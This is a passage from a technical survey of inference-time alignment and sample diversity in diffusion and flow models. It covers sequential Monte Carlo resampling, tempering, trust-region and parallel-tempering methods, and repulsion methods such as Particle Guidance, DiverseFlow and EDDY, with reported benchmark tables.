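*SteeringTTA* (2025) describes a common rule of resampling only when the ESS falls below half the number of particles. This avoids unnecessary resampling but does not help once one particle dominates. *VASR* (2026) also reduces the randomness of resampling itself by using systematic resampling, which, unlike the standard resampling method, keeps every particle when the weights are equal.

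Collapse affects the particles within one run. A user who runs SMC separately for each image and keeps one particle from each run gets independent images, but needs K times the computation. The remaining error is usually too little guidance rather than too little diversity. In the two-value example with λ = 1, resampling one of four finished samples gives +1 with probability 68%, compared with 73% under the exact target and 50% without guidance.

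### Tempering

Tempering starts with a fraction of λ and raises it gradually to the full value. In the four-image example, using a quarter of λ increases the ESS from 1.14 to 3.0. Four such rounds would favour the best image as strongly as one round at full λ if nothing changed between them. Tempering helps because the noise added between rounds lets copies separate and gives the sampler better predictions before it applies the full λ.

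Kim, Kim and Park (2025), in *Test-time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-optimization*, combine tempering with gradient guidance in DAS. At each step, they use the reward gradient to propose new particles, score the particles' predicted endpoints, and compute how probable each move is under the original model. They select particles using both the scores and these probabilities, which corrects for the gradient's bias. The weight on the reward starts at zero, so Gaussian noise is already a correct sample of the first target and all particles begin with equal weights. *Asymptotically Exact Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026) restates the guarantee that the weighted particles converge to the tilted target as their number grows.

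Kim and colleagues report that DAS matches or exceeds the rewards of fine-tuning while preserving diversity. The test by Lee and colleagues supports this, as DAS kept the original model's LPIPS diversity. Two reinforcement learning methods in the same test, DDPO and TDPO, had lower aesthetic scores than DAS, and their diversity fell from 0.65 to 0.48 and 0.39 respectively. With DAS, ImageReward rose from 0.90 to 1.07, although DAS did not optimise it. These results show no sign of the near-copies that SMC produced on Stable Diffusion 3.

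The right schedule depends on the task. *VGAS* (2026) reports that the spread of particle scores changes by a factor of 3.7 to 27.7 along the path, so a fixed weight selects much more strongly at some steps than at others. One established solution is to increase the weight at each step by an amount that keeps the ESS at a set level. *VGAS* instead adjusts the resampling strength to the measured spread of the scores.

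### Trust regions

Another way to avoid dominant weights is to move the particles towards good regions before weighting them. The ideal look-ahead function is

ψ(x_t) = E[e^(−λJ(x1)) | x_t]

The function ψ measures how promising a partial sample is, averaged over all the endpoints it could still reach. If the sampler favours moves in proportion to ψ, all the final weights are equal and resampling is unnecessary. Computing ψ exactly takes too much computation, so it has to be learned, and early attempts to do so suffer from the same uneven weights that resampling is meant to correct.

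In *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) introduce TRI-TSMC, a method that limits how far the sampler can move in each round of learning. They look for the distribution closest to the target within a fixed KL divergence of the current sampler. The solution tempers the importance weights by raising them all to a power between 0 and 1, which the KL limit determines. A network then learns from the reweighted paths, and the next round starts from the improved sampler.

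They used text from a diffusion language model to compare it with FK-Steering, an SMC method that moves particles with the base model. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model, so lower values indicate more fluent text.

| Method | Paths in total | Perplexity | Grammar score | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1 | 104.4 | 0.223 | 0.919 |
| Best-of-N | 48 | 44.1 | 0.371 | 0.852 |
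| FK-Steering | 48 | 36.7 | 0.393 | 0.831 |
| TRI-TSMC | 48 | 29.8 | 0.727 | 0.774 |

Each method made the text more fluent and less varied. Fluent text uses fewer unusual word pairs, so some of this loss of variety is intended, but without samples from the exact target we can't tell how much. The grammar scores can't be compared fairly either, because TRI-TSMC's reward included grammar and FK-Steering's did not.

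On Stable Diffusion 1.5, TRI-TSMC reached an ImageReward of 0.979, against 0.945 for best-of-8. Best-of-8 scored higher on GenEval (0.670 against 0.601) and slightly higher on a second preference score. Wang, Yang and colleagues did not measure image diversity, so the results show stronger optimisation of the chosen reward but not that a trust region preserves variety.

### Parallel tempering

Tempering along the path cannot help if no particle starts near a good region. *Parallel Tempering Initial Sampling in Inference-Time Reward Alignment* (Oh, Kim and Lee, 2026) shows that if only a fraction ε of the starting noise leads to high rewards, and the reward gap is large enough, the KL divergence between the ideal starting noise and ordinary noise grows at least in proportion to ln(1/ε). The number of particles needed can grow exponentially with this divergence. If one noise vector in 10,000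 leads to a good image, SMC needs on the order of 10,000 particles.

*Psi-Sampler* (2025) addresses this by running Langevin-type chains on the starting noise before SMC begins. As in the two-moons test, such chains can get stuck in one mode. Oh and colleagues therefore run four chains side by side, with weights λ, λ/2, λ/4 and λ/8. The chains with small weights move easily between modes, while the chain with the full weight samples the actual target. Every five steps, neighbouring chains may exchange their current noise. The first two chains do so with probability

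min(1, exp[(λ/2)·(J_full − J_half)])

where J_full and J_half are the predicted costs of the samples in the chains with weights λ and λ/2. The chain with the full weight always accepts a sample with a lower cost. If λ = 10 and the other sample costs 0.2 more, the exchange still happens 37% of the time. This rule leaves the target of each chain unchanged, so the exchanges improve exploration without biasing the result.

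Oh and colleagues tested the method, called PATHS, on prompts that specify the number of objects. Every method used FLUX.1-schnell and 1,000 reward evaluations. The table gives the count error estimated by the reward model.

| Method | Complex prompts | Simple prompts |
|---|---|---|
| SMC without tempering | 3.250 | 1.305 |
| DAS | 3.108 | 0.904 |
| Langevin-type chains, then SMC | 4.181 | 0.644 |
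| Best of four separate chains, then SMC | 2.463 | 0.763 |
| PATHS | 1.725 | 0.963 |

PATHS had by far the lowest error on complex prompts, and the comparison with four separate chains suggests that the exchanges were the reason. On simple prompts it did worse than DAS and both of the other chain methods, probably because good images were easy to find and the extra chains used part of the budget. When the task was to place several objects in given positions, the steering reward was almost the same for PATHS (0.266) and the best of four chains (0.265).

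These scores measure how well a method finds good images, but not whether it finds the different arrangements in the right proportions. The image tests included no measure of diversity, although PATHS matched the target most closely in a two-dimensional demonstration with one dominant mode and eight minor ones.

Jain and colleagues improve the early decisions by using rewards from finished samples instead of unreliable early predictions. Their sampler stores partial samples as a tree. Each run finishes a sample from one of the branches and uses its reward to update the estimated value of every earlier point on that path. Later runs use these values to choose branches. The method converges to the tilted target as the number of runs grows. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, it matched the FID of the best competing method with up to ten times less computation.

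### What exact sampling leaves unchanged

An exact sampler still narrows the distribution to the degree set by λ. If a large λ has removed a mode, recovering it requires a lower λ or a different cost. The sampler also reproduces the errors of a proxy cost, as the linear-cost example showed.

Training towards the tilted target has the same limits. *Diffusion Alignment Beyond KL* (Ou, Si and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a loss whose optimum is the tilted target. One variant raised the human-preference score used in training from 0.237 to 0.282, but DreamSim diversity fell from 0.439 to 0.292 and the match between image and prompt got slightly worse. Ou and colleagues regard this as a sign of reward hacking. A second variant reached a preference score of 0.272 with a diversity of 0.367. The two variants should share an optimum if their settings are the same, so at least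 one probably had not reached it, and part of the drop in diversity may come from the training rather than from the target itself.

An inaccurate sampler can protect against a bad proxy. As with best-of-N, choosing one of four finished samples makes no outcome more than four times as probable. An exact sampler with a very large λ has no such limit in practice, and it will produce rare samples that the proxy overrates. A λ that was harmless with four candidates may be far too large for an accurate sampler, so anyone who switches to one should reconsider the value.

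## Rewarding differences between samples

Independent samples often repeat one another, even when the sampler is exact. If a distribution has ten equally likely modes, ten independent draws cover only about 6.5 of them on average. Some methods therefore generate samples as a set and push them apart, so that a few samples cover more of the distribution.

### Why the term has to be joint

A penalty on each sample separately doesn't count copies against a set, so a term that rewards variety has to depend on all the samples together. Corso, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Particle Guidance*, use a function Φ that is larger when the samples differ more. For two finished samples a and b, each of which should follow the tilted target, this gives the joint distribution

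q(a, b) ∝ Φ(a, b)·p_λ(a)·p_λ(b)

Among joint distributions with the same average value of ln Φ, this one has the smallest KL divergence from independent sampling.

In the two-value example with λ = 1, the tilted target puts 73% of samples at +1. Suppose Φ is 1 for a pair with different values and 1/e for a pair with the same value.

| How the pair is drawn | Pairs that contain both values | Samples at +1 |
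|---|---|---|
| Independently | 39% | 73% |
| With Φ | 64% | 64% |
| With unlimited repulsion | 100% | 50% |
| From opposite starting noises, x0 and −x0 | 54% | 73% |

Repulsion produces more mixed pairs, but it also moves the individual samples away from the tilted target by making the rarer value more common. Starting the two samples from opposite noises, x0 and −x0, avoids this. Under exact guidance, only noise below −0.62 leads to −1, so the two samples can't both end there. Each starting point is still ordinary Gaussian noise, so each sample still follows the target. No method can produce more than 54% mixed pairs without changing the 73% share of the more common value, since every mixed pair needs a sample at −1.

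### DiverseFlow

DiverseFlow, by Morshed and Boddeti, measures diversity by the volume that a set of samples spans. It repeats four operations along the path:

1. Predict the endpoint of every partly generated sample from its current velocity.
2. Extract features F_i from each prediction with a vision network, and compute the similarity of every pair, L_ij = exp(−h·‖F_i − F_j‖²/m). Here m is the median squared distance, and h sets how quickly similarity falls with distance.
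3. Compute the diversity measure D = det(L)/det(L + I), where I is the identity matrix.
4. Add the gradient of ln D with respect to each x_t, suitably scaled, to that sample's velocity.

The main formula in the paper subtracts this gradient, which would pull the samples together, but one of its algorithms has the correct sign.

The measure comes from determinantal point processes, which are probability models of points that repel one another. For two samples with similarity s, it equals (1 − s²)/(4 − s²). This is 0.25 for completely dissimilar samples, 0.06 at s = 0.9 and 0 for exact copies. Particle Guidance instead adds up the pairwise similarities, so exact copies receive only a finite penalty.

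To discourage implausible samples, DiverseFlow also extrapolates each path backwards to its apparent starting noise. If that noise vector is too long, the method shrinks the sample's entries in L, which lowers D. Like the norm penalty in noise optimisation, this checks only the length of the noise vector.

On ImageNet, recall falls as the classifier-free guidance weight γ rises, and DiverseFlow recovered part of that loss. At γ = 2, it raised recall from 0.41 to 0.46 and lowered precision from 0.77 to 0.76. At γ = 4, it raised recall from 0.26 to 0.38 and precision from 0.69 to 0.70. At γ = 1, it changed neither recall nor precision.

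Lowering the weight can raise recall more than adding repulsion at a high weight. At γ = 1.5, the unmodified model had a recall of 0.44 and a precision of 0.69. Its recall was higher than DiverseFlow's at γ = 4, and its precision was almost the same. DiverseFlow was more useful at γ = 2, where it had a recall of 0.46 and a precision of 0.76. The unmodified model did not match both figures at any tested weight.

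Morshed and Boddeti also tried 30 prompts with more than one meaning, such as "a famous boxer", which can describe an athlete or a dog. With 100 samples per prompt, the number of prompts whose images showed more than one meaning rose from 10 to 15 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 9 to 13 on Stable Diffusion 3. Some images blended two meanings, such as one for "a buck" that showed a coin with a deer's head. Morshed and Boddeti attribute such blends to the underlying model.

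The gradient passes through both the image decoder and the vision network, which takes so much memory that only four images could be generated at a time. The paper suggests generating larger sets in batches and repelling each new batch from the stored images as well.

### Spreading features inside the network

In *Don't Settle at the Mode!*, Bhat, Parihar and colleagues (2026) push apart the samples' features inside the flow model, which avoids the need for the decoder and the external vision network. In FLUX.1-dev, they do this at the second of 57 network blocks and only between t = 0 and t = 0.2. At each step in that interval, 30 gradient updates make the samples' features less similar. The method then passes the updated features through the same block again and combines the output, weighted at 40%, with the updated features, weighted at 60%.

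The second pass is meant to bring the features back towards those of plausible images. Bhat and colleagues call it a projection, but support this with experiments rather than a proof. With too little of this correction, the images became more varied but fitted the prompt less well.

The comparison used eight generated images for each of 553 GenEval prompts. Group Inference, one of the methods compared, starts with many candidates and selects a varied subset of good ones during generation.

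| Method | Time (seconds) | Vendi score, maximum 8 | CLIPScore | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 1.59 | 2.77 | 32.43 | 23.37 |
| Particle Guidance | 2.94 | 3.16 | 32.22 | 23.13 |
| Feature self-guidance | 1.70 | 3.57 | 32.05 | 22.92 |
| Group Inference, 8 of 128 | 4.55 | 3.61 | 32.37 | 23.28 |

Feature self-guidance took 7% longer than independent sampling, and its samples were almost as diverse as those from Group Inference, which took nearly three times as long. But Group Inference had better prompt and preference scores, so the faster method's samples were somewhat lower in quality. In a study with 15 volunteers and 20 comparisons, the volunteers clearly preferred feature self-guidance for diversity, and it was competitive on quality and prompt fit.

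### Starting where guidance is weak

Li, Liu and Kawaguchi (2026), in *Initialization is Half the Battle*, change only the starting noise, and their samples do not interact. They argue that samples crowd into a dominant mode when they start from noise where classifier-free guidance pulls hard. They measure this pull by the distance U between the endpoints that the model predicts with and without the prompt. Their method, DivIn, then uses Langevin steps to draw noise from a density proportional to

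p0(x0)·e^(−τU(x0))

where τ sets how strongly the method avoids the pull. A single step is usually enough to have an effect.

On ImageNet classes with Stable Diffusion 1.4, a diffusion model, one step raised recall from 0.503 to 0.569, lowered precision from 0.833 to 0.825, and took about 3% more time. Without the random part of the Langevin step, recall reached only 0.541. Raising τ from 0.6 to 1 increased recall to 0.607 but reduced precision to 0.807.

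The gain was smaller on Stable Diffusion 3.5, a flow model, where the Vendi score for four images rose from 1.80 to 1.86. This may be because an exactly trained flow predicts the same endpoint, the average of the data, from every starting noise at time 0. U would then be constant, and the method could respond only to the network's errors.

Li and colleagues support their explanation with a correlation of −0.4 between U and diversity across 1,000 prompts. However, a very specific prompt could cause both a strong pull and low diversity, so the correlation does not show that choosing different noise for the same prompt would help. If U varies, the source-guidance theorem implies that the method also changes the target, because it multiplies each sample's density by e^(−τU).

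### Optimising the whole distribution

*Flow Density Control* (De Santi, Vlastelica and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes the model so that even its independent samples are more varied. Ordinary fine-tuning maximises the average of a reward computed separately for each sample. Flow Density Control can also optimise properties of the whole distribution, such as its entropy or the average reward of its best 1% of samples.

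The method turns such a goal into a series of ordinary fine-tuning problems. For entropy, the reward for a sample x in each round is −ln q(x), where q is the current model's distribution, so rarer samples get higher rewards. Adjoint Matching fine-tunes the model on this reward, with a KL penalty for moving away from the current model. The method then recomputes the reward, which has fallen for samples that have become more common, and repeats. If the objective is concave and every step is exact, the remaining error falls at least as fast as 1/k, where k is the number of rounds.

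The effect of an entropy bonus is easy to calculate. Subtracting η times the entropy from the objective of exact guidance gives

λ·E_q[J] + KL(q‖p) − η·entropy(q)

and the best distribution is proportional to p_λ(x)^(1/(1+η)). In the earlier example with a cost gap of 0.1 and λ = 50, the second mode had a share of 0.67%. With η = 1, its share rises to 7.6%.

The bonus also reduces the difference in density between good and bad samples. A bad sample with a millionth of a good sample's density without the bonus would have a thousandth of it at η = 1. Far more images are implausible than plausible, so a large bonus could make most of the output bad.

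De Santi and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the prompt "A creative bridge design", using entropy with a KL weight of only 0.001 (η = 1,000). The exact optimum at this weight would be almost flat, but they ran only two rounds, and both the Vendi score and the CLIP score rose. This shows that a short run can help, but not that the objective's optimum is desirable.

In a molecule test, they maximised the average reward of the best 0.2% of samples. This average reached 41.8, compared with 39.7 for Adjoint Matching, but the average over all samples was lower (27.5 against 29.1). They leave open how much the extra flexibility will help in particular applications.

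*Controllable Diverse Sampling through Pullback Directions* (2026) points out that fine-tuning for diversity requires compute-intensive sampling through the model. *Steepest Guidance* (2026) avoids fine-tuning by using entropy as a reward during sampling, and shows more varied images in a batch of eight.

### Dependent samples

The loss of independence does little harm when a designer wants four different images to choose from, but it matters more when the samples represent a Bayesian posterior. In the two-value example, repulsion would give an estimated probability of 64% instead of 73%, and the usual error estimates, which assume independent samples, would also be wrong.

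Corso and colleagues reply that many uses do not require each sample to keep its original distribution. For uses that do, they derive a version with a learned correction that restores that distribution, but their experiments use a fixed Φ without the correction. Adding the gradient of a fixed Φ also doesn't generally produce the intended joint distribution, because the changes at successive steps are inconsistent.

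In *Diverse Sampling in Diffusion Models with Divergence-Free Particle Guidance*, Vinograd, Achituve and Fetaya (2026) looked for an interaction between samples that changes their individual paths without changing the density. They proved that if the samples start out independent, interactions of this type leave them independent and add no diversity.

EDDY starts from negatively correlated noise. It draws several noise vectors, subtracts their mean and rescales them, which for two samples gives x0 and −x0. The interaction between samples can then increase diversity, but it may also shift the distribution of each sample. On images, the correlated noise alone did not change the measurements. Some of EDDY's diversity came from the solver's large steps, so that part might disappear with smaller steps.

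On a two-dimensional mixture of five equal modes, EDDY covered more modes than independent sampling. Six statistical tests found no significant shift in the individual samples for either EDDY or Particle Guidance. This is an easy case because the modes are equal, so there is no rarer mode for repulsion to push samples towards.

### Variety at the expense of quality

Vinograd and colleagues also compared the methods on FLUX.2-klein, with four images for each of 2,048 prompts. The table shows their medium-diversity settings. They computed FID from one image per set, so it measures how far individual images moved from the base distribution.

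| Method | Similarity within a set | FID | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 0.693 | 24.6 | 5.93 |
| EDDY | 0.535 | 33.4 | 5.68 |
| Particle Guidance | 0.532 | 62.5 | 5.07 |
| DiverseFlow | 0.559 | 70.5 | 5.12 |

All three methods made the images less alike, but FID more than doubled with Particle Guidance and DiverseFlow. The lower aesthetic scores and visible artefacts suggest that image quality fell, although good images of a rarer kind would also raise FID.

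Morshed and Boddeti's results were more favourable to their method, DiverseFlow. On ambiguous prompts, it produced more varied samples than independent sampling at similar quality, while Particle Guidance produced artefacts. The results probably differ because of how strongly each team applied the methods, since Vinograd and colleagues tuned theirs to reach similar levels of diversity.

Repulsion does not always reduce quality. Corso and colleagues applied Particle Guidance to a model that generates three-dimensional molecular shapes. The model found 77.0% of the reference shapes, up from 72.7%, and 68.9% of its generated shapes were close to a reference, up from 55.2%. They measured similarity by the angles of rotatable bonds, so repulsion changed the shape without stretching the bonds. A suitable measure of difference may therefore avoid much of the damage seen in images.

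Limiting repulsion to the early steps also helps. *Rethinking Test Time Scaling for Flow-Matching Generative Models* (2025) pushes features apart only in the first few steps, because later repulsion can introduce artefacts. EDDY and feature self-guidance also act only early, which leaves the model time to correct mistakes. *TokenRepel* (2026) criticises earlier methods for rarely including an explicit correction to preserve fidelity.

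### Diversity scores as proxies

A diversity score is itself a proxy, and maximising it can produce differences that nobody wants. The clearest example is CADS, which adds noise to the model's representation of the prompt. When Bhat and colleagues tested it on FLUX.1-dev, its Vendi score was 7.31 out of 8, by far the highest of any method. But its CLIPScore fell from 32.43 to 18.05, because the images bore little relation to the prompts.

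A milder effect can be harmless. In Li and colleagues' test on Stable Diffusion 3.5, CADS raised the Vendi score slightly, from 1.80 to 1.88, and the CLIP score hardly changed (34.04 to 33.97). The models differ, but the contrast with the stronger effect resembles reward over-optimisation.

The evidence is weaker when a method optimises nearly the same features used to measure diversity. Vinograd and colleagues steer with a small DINOv2 network and evaluate with a larger one, and GARDO's diversity term raises a similar problem. Feature self-guidance does not use the evaluation networks during generation, and it improves four different diversity measures.

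Artefacts are less likely to raise recall than to lower a similarity score, because a distorted image is unlikely to lie close to a real one. DiverseFlow's higher recall at nearly unchanged precision is therefore better evidence of useful variety than a lower similarity score alone. However, recall doesn't measure whether the added modes appear in the right proportions.
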